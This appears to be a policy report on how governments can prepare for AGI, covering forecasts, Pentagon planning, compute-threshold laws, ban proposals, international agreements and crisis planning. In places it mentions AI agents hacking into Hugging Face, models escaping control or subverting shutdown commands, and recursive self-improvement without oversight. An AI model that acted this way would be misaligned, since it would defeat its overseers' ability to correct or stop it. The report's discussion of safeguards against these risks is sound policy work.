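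Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and by the same arithmetic AI alone would then have multiplied the pace by between 1.2 and 2.4.

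Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the speed-up is real, it is a reason both to expect AGI sooner and to trust the model less. Several other calculations by the group gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These aren't independent checks, because most of them extend recent trends and some rely on developers' reports about themselves. The group wants an industry-wide pause, so it has an interest in sounding urgent, but it publishes its methods and has sometimes moved its dates later.

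According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November). Erdil doubts that AI can keep finding large improvements in AI software with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data, and gave a 10–20% chance of such a runaway process over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

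The two disagree less about policy than their dates might suggest. Patel reports that both think society needs a plan for this possibility and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Even Erdil's 10% is well above the 4% break-even probability in the earlier invented example, so a government that listened only to Erdil would still have reason to prepare. Officials can soon check some of Erdil's predictions, including that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

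### Planning for several futures

Governments can plan for AGI without deciding which forecaster is right. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is, and the RAND review recommends that governments treat AGI the same way. It also recommends that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under a particular treaty or investment. An unconditional forecast, such as a 20% chance of AGI by some year, doesn't show a minister what any policy would achieve.

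The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, has tried this kind of planning. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, updates scenarios the office first developed in 2023. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) explains that the five futures range from slowing progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with substantial economic effects. GO-Science wants policymakers to use the scenarios to test their assumptions and find policies that hold up in different futures.

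Suppose a ministry proposes a five-year programme to train office workers to supervise AI. If progress slows, the programme could be good value. If AI advances rapidly, it may do the supervising itself before the first trainees finish. A series of six-month courses, which the ministry could change or cancel each year, would probably do reasonably well in both cases. Officials can reach this conclusion without estimating how likely either future is.

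The lack of probabilities is also a weakness, because without them the Treasury can't work out how much to spend on each of the five scenarios. Officials may concentrate on the scenario that suits them, and departments can ignore the document because it says it is not a statement of policy. The document may also age quickly. The office didn't publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

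The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a broader framework for governing technologies before they arrive. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* applies it to AI. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The names are abstract, but a government could use each of them to prepare for AGI:

- **Guiding values:** A defence ministry could settle which decisions a person must always make before it buys a system capable of making them.
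- **Strategic intelligence:** A science ministry could compare companies' claims with secret tests and outside forecasts every month.
- **Stakeholder engagement:** The European Commission, whose senior officials met mostly with industry about AI in 2023, could reserve some meetings for independent scientists and trade unions.
- **Agile regulation:** A regulator could give each compulsory test a review date, so that it can replace the test once every model passes.
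- **International co-operation:** Countries with testing institutes could share results, so that one institute's discovery warns the others.

The elements are most useful as a checklist for finding gaps in a plan. The UK scenarios, for instance, are mainly strategic intelligence, and a government that did nothing else would have good descriptions of possible futures but no new rules.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

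The American defence law of December 2025 made named officials responsible for thinking about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (US Congress, 2025) requires the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to jointly lead the AI Futures Steering Committee. The other 11 named members are the seconds-in-command of the five main armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The secretary of defence may add others, including representatives of defence innovation centres, but the law doesn't reserve a seat for the Commerce Department's testing centre or for independent scientists.

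The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast how AI could reach that point over several time horizons, looking at AI agents, new kinds of chips and the infrastructure they need. It must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it. Finally, it must write a strategy for the Pentagon's use of advanced AI. This must include limits that keep people involved in decisions where appropriate, an assessment of whether commanders can override the AI, and estimates of the money and staff required.

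These duties are unusually specific for a law about AGI, but the law doesn't define AGI. The committee's members could therefore disagree about whether a system like GPT-6 Astra already falls under their AGI duties. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the bill.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee, which must meet at least every three months, by 1 April 2026. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. The arrangement expires on 31 December 2027.

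It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on law-ai.org, found no public material as of 30 June showing whether the Pentagon had set it up on time or whether it had met. They note that the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the silence is weak evidence of neglect. They are more worried about the committee's capacity. The law provides no staff or budget, the members are extremely busy, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Members might then leave the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle disputes between the services.

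Congress has shown some interest. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon requesting a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In the letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asks whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States would notice if China built advanced AI in secret data centres. These are good questions about AGI, but all six suggested topics concern competition with China. An official who followed the letter could produce a useful report that hardly mentioned the danger of losing control of an American system.

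The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, is a member of the committee by law. On 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, Stanley told a House subcommittee that AI had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and that 1.2 million people had used the Pentagon's AI platform (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The statement mentions neither the committee nor AGI. Stanley may have preferred to talk about tools already in use, but the statement also sets out the department's AI strategy, which one would expect to include at least a sentence on preparing for AGI.

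Stanley's office has let a similar body lapse before. The Pentagon's council on the responsible use of AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which describes a report by the Government Accountability Office. Officials blamed other priorities. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Stanley's office had also filled only three of its ten posts for this work by February 2026. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, but its mission stayed the same, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026).

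The White House has been more visibly active. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported on its new order on 29 September, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that its AI task force had adopted a charter by mid-October. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the next defence law that would make the Pentagon's AI office responsible for preparing for AGI. This could be better than relying on a committee that expires in 2027, provided the office has enough staff.

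### Is 18 months fast enough?

Senator Mike Rounds first proposed the committee on 31 July 2025 as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Its report is due 18 months after that date. Passing the law took about four and a half of those months, and the Pentagon then had three and a half months to set up the committee. That left ten months for the committee to do its work.

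In the lead-time condition, almost all of the 18 months count towards D, the time officials take to decide, because a report only helps with the decision. Getting new equipment, staff or training comes afterwards and counts towards A, the time taken to act. After the report, the next US budget year starts in October 2027, so unless the Pentagon moves existing money, A adds at least eight months, bringing the total to at least 26 months.

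The table compares the forecasts with the committee's schedule and with a hypothetical new 18-month process. If that process started on 10 November 2026, the day of the AI Futures Project's update, it would end in May 2028. For forecasts of the form "before 2028", the table uses the last possible date, which gives the government the most time.

| Forecast | Date used | Time left after the committee's report | Time left after a new 18-month process |
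|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's fastest calculation, superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | Under a month | None, 15 months late |
| AI Futures Project, 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts | End of 2027 | 11 months | None, 4 months late |
| Erdil, about 20% chance of AI that beats any expert | End of 2028 | 23 months | Over 7 months |
| Erdil's median for full automation | Start of 2040 | Almost 13 years | Over 11 years |

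If Erdil's median is right, the Pentagon will have time to repeat the whole exercise several times, but if the AI Futures Project is right, the report will be nearly useless as a forecast, because the events it is meant to anticipate will begin around the time Congress reads it. Its policies could still help, but only if the Pentagon carried them out within months and without waiting for new funding. The military has probably heard of the short forecasts, since *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered them in November for Defense One, a news site about the armed forces.

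The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because the Pentagon can act before the report is finished. The two leaders could order new tests or security measures the day after a meeting, and the 2025 proposal was an early response to a distant possibility. But other parts of the law are no faster. One gives a separate team until June 2027 to design a standard assessment for the Pentagon's AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. AI developers release new models many times a year, so some of those assessments will probably cover models that the military has already replaced.

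Congress could easily have found out sooner whether the Steering Committee existed. As Basumallik and colleagues note, it required the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each of that team's main deadlines. If the same rule had applied to the Steering Committee, Congress would have known by 1 May 2026.

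## Rules and agreements settled before AGI arrives

A government can respond faster to a warning if it has already decided what to do. In the earlier example, officials with 12 months' warning spent eight months deciding and eight more acting, so they finished too late. Suppose instead that legislators had done the deciding beforehand and written the response into law, so that officials needed only a month to confirm that the danger was real. They would then finish in nine months, three months early.

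A rule settled before AGI arrives needs a trigger, which is the condition that brings it into force. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what the condition is, who measures it, what happens when a model meets it, and who can lift the rule afterwards.

A law could restrict models that can break into a well-defended practice network in at least half of their attempts. A public testing institute would run the test within two weeks of the end of training. If a model met that threshold, its developer would have to keep it on secured computers and could not release it. The institute would lift the restriction once the developer's safeguards had withstood a month of determined attempts to get round them. The restriction would lapse after six months unless the institute renewed it. Without this time limit, the restriction could remain after the danger had passed, and developers would have a strong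 reason to avoid the test.

### Who takes the measurements

Developers have set their own rules for when a model needs particular safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. In August 2026 the company said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the framework's most dangerous rating. About a week later, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models met these thresholds. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI may have given the work to other staff. But a company that enforces its own rules can reorganise the staff who enforce them at any time.

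Outside assessors are more independent, though they still depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company's internal evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but legislators couldn't check its reasoning. A law could solve this fairly easily by letting the assessor show the evidence to a regulator in confidence. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which would be harder for a law to deal with because a trigger has to be based on a yes-or-no answer.

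Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed going further by tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A regulator could base a good trigger on such measurements, but for now the evaluators will have access at the company's invitation.

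OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different trigger in November. Under his proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so better models have lower loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

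Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. The loss figures OpenAI published were also for its own code, which other companies cannot use as a test. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would take its own measurements and decide for itself when it was ready to go on. This is better than no limit, but a company falling behind its rivals would be under great pressure to find that it had reached the milestone.

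### Different triggers for different policies

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to match each policy to the stage of AGI's arrival that creates the problem it addresses. Security rules should therefore respond to the abilities a model shows in tests before its release. Officials should also consider the obstacles attackers face, because an ability doesn't always change the danger much if an attacker may still lack a laboratory or a way past the defences.

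Other policies can wait. A health ministry doesn't need detailed rules for AI surgeons until hospitals want to use them. Governments can adjust jobs policy as unemployment, wages and productivity change. In the reviewers' view, research funding needs no trigger, because laboratories and training programmes take years to build and lose a great deal when the money stops and starts.

Even so, a government that waits for unemployment to rise before designing its response will act too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, benefits that workers can take from job to job and funding for better unemployment insurance all take years of legislative and administrative work. A legislature could do that work now and use the trigger only to start payments. If AI replaced much office work within months, retraining might not help, because there might be few comparable jobs to retrain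 for.

The review warns against treating its signs of progress as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

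This is good advice about drastic measures, but the history also supports the opposite conclusion. No government had committed to acting when AI passed those exams, so it is unsurprising that none did. A reasonable compromise would be to make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as extra tests or tighter security. Costly steps, such as stopping a training run, could be left to a named official who must decide within a fixed number of days.

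### The 10²⁶ threshold in state law

The best-known American triggers so far depend on size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had expanded it that July into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies, following advice from experts convened by the governor (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Technology industry lobbying then weakened it (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Eleven months later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

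As passed in 2025, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish information about each new frontier model when it releases it, and report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models within 15 days. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

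New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, the same $500 million threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output.

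On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's does, so the low totals are not a result of how Anthropic counts.

By California's definition, then, most of that year's Claude models were not frontier models. Anthropic did not have to publish a report on them or tell the state about incidents involving them. It usually publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a more secretive company could build an equally capable model and legally say nothing. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer because, as a reply to backslashN points out, its largest models, such as Mythos, may well have exceeded the threshold.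 A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either law, however dangerous the models were.

The threshold became outdated this quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 passed would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that.

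At a sixfold annual gain, lowering the threshold tenfold would help for only about 15 months. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will exceed the threshold with models far weaker than the best. A fixed number may therefore both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones, so Sacks and those who want a lower threshold can both be right.

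Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whichever models those companies build. This would cover Anthropic without anyone counting operations, though it could miss a small company with a breakthrough method. A law could still use spending or computing power as a simple first screen to decide whose models the government tests, then use the test results to decide what happens next.

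SB 53 includes a process for updating its definitions, but it is slow. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and the legislature must then pass any change. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance around the world, so other governments may copy an outdated number along with the law's better parts.

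A law with a flawed threshold is not necessarily worse than no law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois will go a little further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits would give the state measurements that the companies didn't make themselves, which it currently lacks.

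### The improvised controls of June 2026

The federal government had no comparable law in June 2026, when it had to decide what to do about a new generation of powerful models. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

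Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Under a normal licensing system, companies know what they have to show, but here the government published neither the condition that led to the withdrawal nor the test that ended it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

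The great advantage of improvising was speed. Commerce acted within days, whereas California's legislature took most of a year to pass SB 53 and New York's law has yet to take effect. Officials who improvise can also respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw. If the two models were dangerous, withdrawing them by an awkward method was better than leaving them on sale while Congress debated.

The drawbacks would grow with repetition. A company that doesn't know why the government acted cannot design its next model to avoid the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to a danger or favouring a rival. Export controls are also poorly suited to handling loss of control. They exist to keep technology from foreign users, so they don't obviously help if a developer loses control of a model on its own computers in California.

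A rule written in advance could let the government act almost as quickly as it could without one. Congress could give a named official the power to suspend a release for 30 days on stated grounds. The official would have to explain the decision confidentially to the company, which could quickly appeal to a court. The official would still need to use judgement, but everyone would know who was responsible for the decision and when the suspension would end.

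### Banning superintelligence in advance

The most ambitious proposed rule would prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills to do this in the United States and the United Kingdom. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would ban AI that can surpass human cognition and performance, undermine or overthrow governments, or subvert shutdown commands.

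The bill would also pause all "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had written safety rules and set up reviews. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the restrictions. Companies that built superintelligence illegally would lose the right to do business, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar compared the prison term with the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation. On the same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a far milder bill that would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

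Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This argument depends on superintelligence being different from most dangerous products. A government can recall a faulty car after a few crashes, but it might not be able to recall a system that outthinks everyone and resists shutdown.

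The main objection is that early rules lock in mistakes. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously, but in 2023 he was nervous about most ways governments might get involved. He thought people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most, and that governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that governments cared too much about beating other countries, so a powerful new agency might speed up the race. He preferred that governments hire knowledgeable staff, learn what other countries' AI can do, pay for safety research and keep their options open.

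Ball, too, expects AI to be enormously important but has argued against regulating it heavily before its dangers are clearer. Sarma and colleagues list ways that premature rules can do harm. Established companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups, restrictions on openly published models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and a badly written rule can hamper defenders who need AI to find software flaws. Legislators also tend to underestimate the loss of inventions that a rule prevents, because nobody can count them.

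The 10²⁶ threshold is good evidence for the objection. Legislators chose a number that seemed reasonable, and about 14 months later most of one leading company's new models fell below it. A ban could have the same problem, because even a careful definition of "advanced" AI might cover harmless products and miss the system the ban's supporters feared.

But Miotti's side has a strong reply, which is that the threshold failed by covering too little and California can amend it, whereas nobody could correct an uncontrollable superintelligence. A ban is also politically easiest before anyone is selling the product, because every year without limits gives developers more customers, investors and data centres that a ban would hurt.

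Karnofsky's worry still applies to the agency that would enforce the ban. It would need to monitor large data centres and have the power to stop them, and a future government could use that power to favour certain companies or to build superintelligence itself. Supporters can answer that a handful of unregulated companies would have similar power with less supervision. It is hard to say which concentration of power would be worse, but a law can at least divide the agency's powers and let courts review its decisions.

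Time limits would reduce the cost of a mistaken rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless ban cost the economy $20 billion a year. If Congress took ten years to repeal it, the mistake would cost $200 billion. If the ban expired after two years unless Congress renewed it, the same mistake would cost $40 billion. A distracted Congress might let a necessary ban lapse, so the law could require a vote before the expiry date and require that members have the latest test results when they vote.

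The American bill handles this badly. Its ban is permanent, and its pause ends when a regulator exists, whether or not AI is safe by then. Congress could end the pause early by creating a weak regulator, or prolong it for years by failing to agree on one. The ban's conditions are also hard to test. Nobody can measure whether a model surpasses human cognition before building it. A model skilled at hacking might already be able to subvert a shutdown command, so that part of the ban could cover systems companies have today.

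A narrower prohibition looks more workable. After the UN meetings of September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for a halt to the most dangerous abilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs ever better successors to itself. Kaplan, whose company is one of those Aguirre wants to restrain, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". They disagree about how much of it to stop and who should decide, but both oppose it without human oversight, and a legislature could start there. It could require named people to approve each major step when AI designs its successor, let inspectors check the records, and review the rule every year. Karnofsky's objection is much weaker against such a rule, because the rule would do little damage if it turned out to be unnecessary.

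### Agreements between states

A large problem with national rules is that developers in other countries can ignore them. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, asked an international panel how the world could govern AGI and published the answers as *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). The project defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, participants could return to the questionnaire as often as they liked to read one another's comments and revise their answers.

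The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* says that 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five governance models. The original report instead lists 41 possible requirements and 338 people who signed in, only 229 of whom answered any questions. Between 179 and 190 people rated the effectiveness of each model.

| Governance model | High or very high | Share |
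|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, assisted by narrow AI systems that monitor AGI | 90 of 179 | 50% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 85 of 184 | 46% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 84 of 187 | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, open to all treaty members | 75 of 180 | 42% |
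| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 of 190 | 41% |

The Millennium Project printed 51% and 47% for the first two models because it added rounded figures. No model had the support of more than about half of its raters, and the best and worst were only nine percentage points apart. The third model would leave AGI to develop without central control, and the fourth, nearly its opposite, would gather AGI's machinery under supervision, yet the two did about equally well. The panel clearly wanted some kind of governance but hadn't agreed on a design.

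It agreed more about what the rules should require. Raters most often gave nine or ten out of ten to the requirement that an AGI be unable to disable its human-controlled off-switch or otherwise prevent human intervention (75%). Next came the requirements that an AGI identify itself as AI (74%) and not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it (73%). Some participants pointed out that switching off an AGI could do harm, for instance if a hospital relied on it.

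Participants gave less support to the means of enforcing these rules. While 66% gave top marks to deterring a dangerous AGI arms race, only 47% did so for unannounced inspections, 38% for cutting off the chips or electricity of serious repeat offenders, and 28% for learning from the verification systems of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Without inspections, an agreement would depend on trust, and rival governments have little of it. Some participants doubted that a UN body could enforce anything, citing the UN's record on nuclear proliferation and landmines. They may have given these measures lower marks because they seemed unrealistic rather than undesirable.

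The figures describe only the panel's views and can't be generalized to the world, or even to AGI experts. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own branches and contacts. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. About 39% of participants came from Europe and only 3% from Africa. The published list includes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but also science fiction writers, many business consultants and five people from a single Basque consulting group. Participants read one another's comments, so their answers weren't fully independent. 60% gave top ratings to Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov invented them for stories about how they go wrong.

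The study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask the project's director, Jerome Glenn, to chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel's members included the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and Russell.

National leaders took up the subject on 21 September 2026, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) proposes compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This trigger is unfinished, because the call doesn't define the thresholds or specify who would measure them, and the only consequence of crossing one is a meeting.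 Still, governments that had already agreed when to meet would save time in a crisis.

The published list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa were among the first to sign. The United States, China, the UK and France were not on the list, although Aguirre reports that France's President Macron pressed for stronger controls that week. A limit that binds every signatory but not the United States or China, which have the leading developers, would have little direct effect on AGI.

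UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A shared pledge to test is useful preparation, because countries that measure different things cannot agree on when a model's abilities have become dangerous.

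Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After his summit with President Xi in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

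An unwritten promise is hard to check. The incident channel may prove more valuable, because the two governments could use it to warn each other about an escaped model before either mistakes it for an attack. They wouldn't need to trust each other's intentions or agree on what AGI is, but they would have to settle beforehand which incidents to report and how quickly, much as California and New York have done for companies.

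A treaty that limited AI development would need much more. Many proposals rely on counting computing power, since large data centres are difficult to hide. BackslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for such plans, because if a company can train a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors have to watch many smaller data centres too. The disclosure weakens these plans but doesn't ruin them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers use far more of it for experiments and for running their models than any single training run requires. Inspectors could therefore track a company's total computing power and how the company uses it, which Anthropic proposes to disclose about itself. That would mean letting a rival country's inspectors see some of what Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish, and neither Washington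 nor Beijing has announced anything close to it.

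## Emergency plans, exercises and government capacity

Treaties and triggers may make an AI emergency less likely, but a government also has to be able to handle one. If a model escaped tonight, officials would have to rely on the staff, legal powers and contacts they already have.

Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and harm to decide what to prepare for. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's plans worked badly against Covid-19, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rankings are even less suitable for AI, because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so officials who rely on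 it could overlook AGI until it has nearly arrived.

Capability-based planning prepares a government for emergencies without having to predict which one will happen. Planners imagine many different emergencies, list what a government would have to be able to do in each, and prepare the abilities that help in most of them or that protect cheaply against the worst. For example, a team that can quickly disconnect a data centre is useful whether criminals, a foreign army or an escaped model is running software there. American officials derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios in the 2000s, and the UK tested 23 of its own across government in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues, a small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, think nobody had seriously applied the method to AI.

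### From scenarios to gaps

The team chose four kinds of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three features with two settings each. For loss of control, the features were whether few or many people have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. This gave eight combinations for each kind of emergency, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. This approach makes it harder to plan only for a favourite threat. In the American list, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the capabilities towards it.

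The result was just under 30 scenarios. The team then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. For every scenario, a rater decides whether the situation calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores its effectiveness (E) and the harm it would do to other people (X), each from 1 to 3. A government can then rank the capabilities by whatever rule it prefers. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example:

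score = (scenarios that call for the capability, with E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) ÷ (all scenarios)

A stricter rule counts only the scenarios where E = 3, which means the capability would change the course of the crisis.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody outside the team checked the scores, so the figures mainly illustrate the method. Mobilising government institutions and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%. Coordination seems to help in nearly every scenario but is seldom decisive on its own.

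A government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities beforehand. The gap between what the scenarios required and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The exact numbers are weakly supported, but the order is plausible because countries already have public health and cybersecurity agencies.

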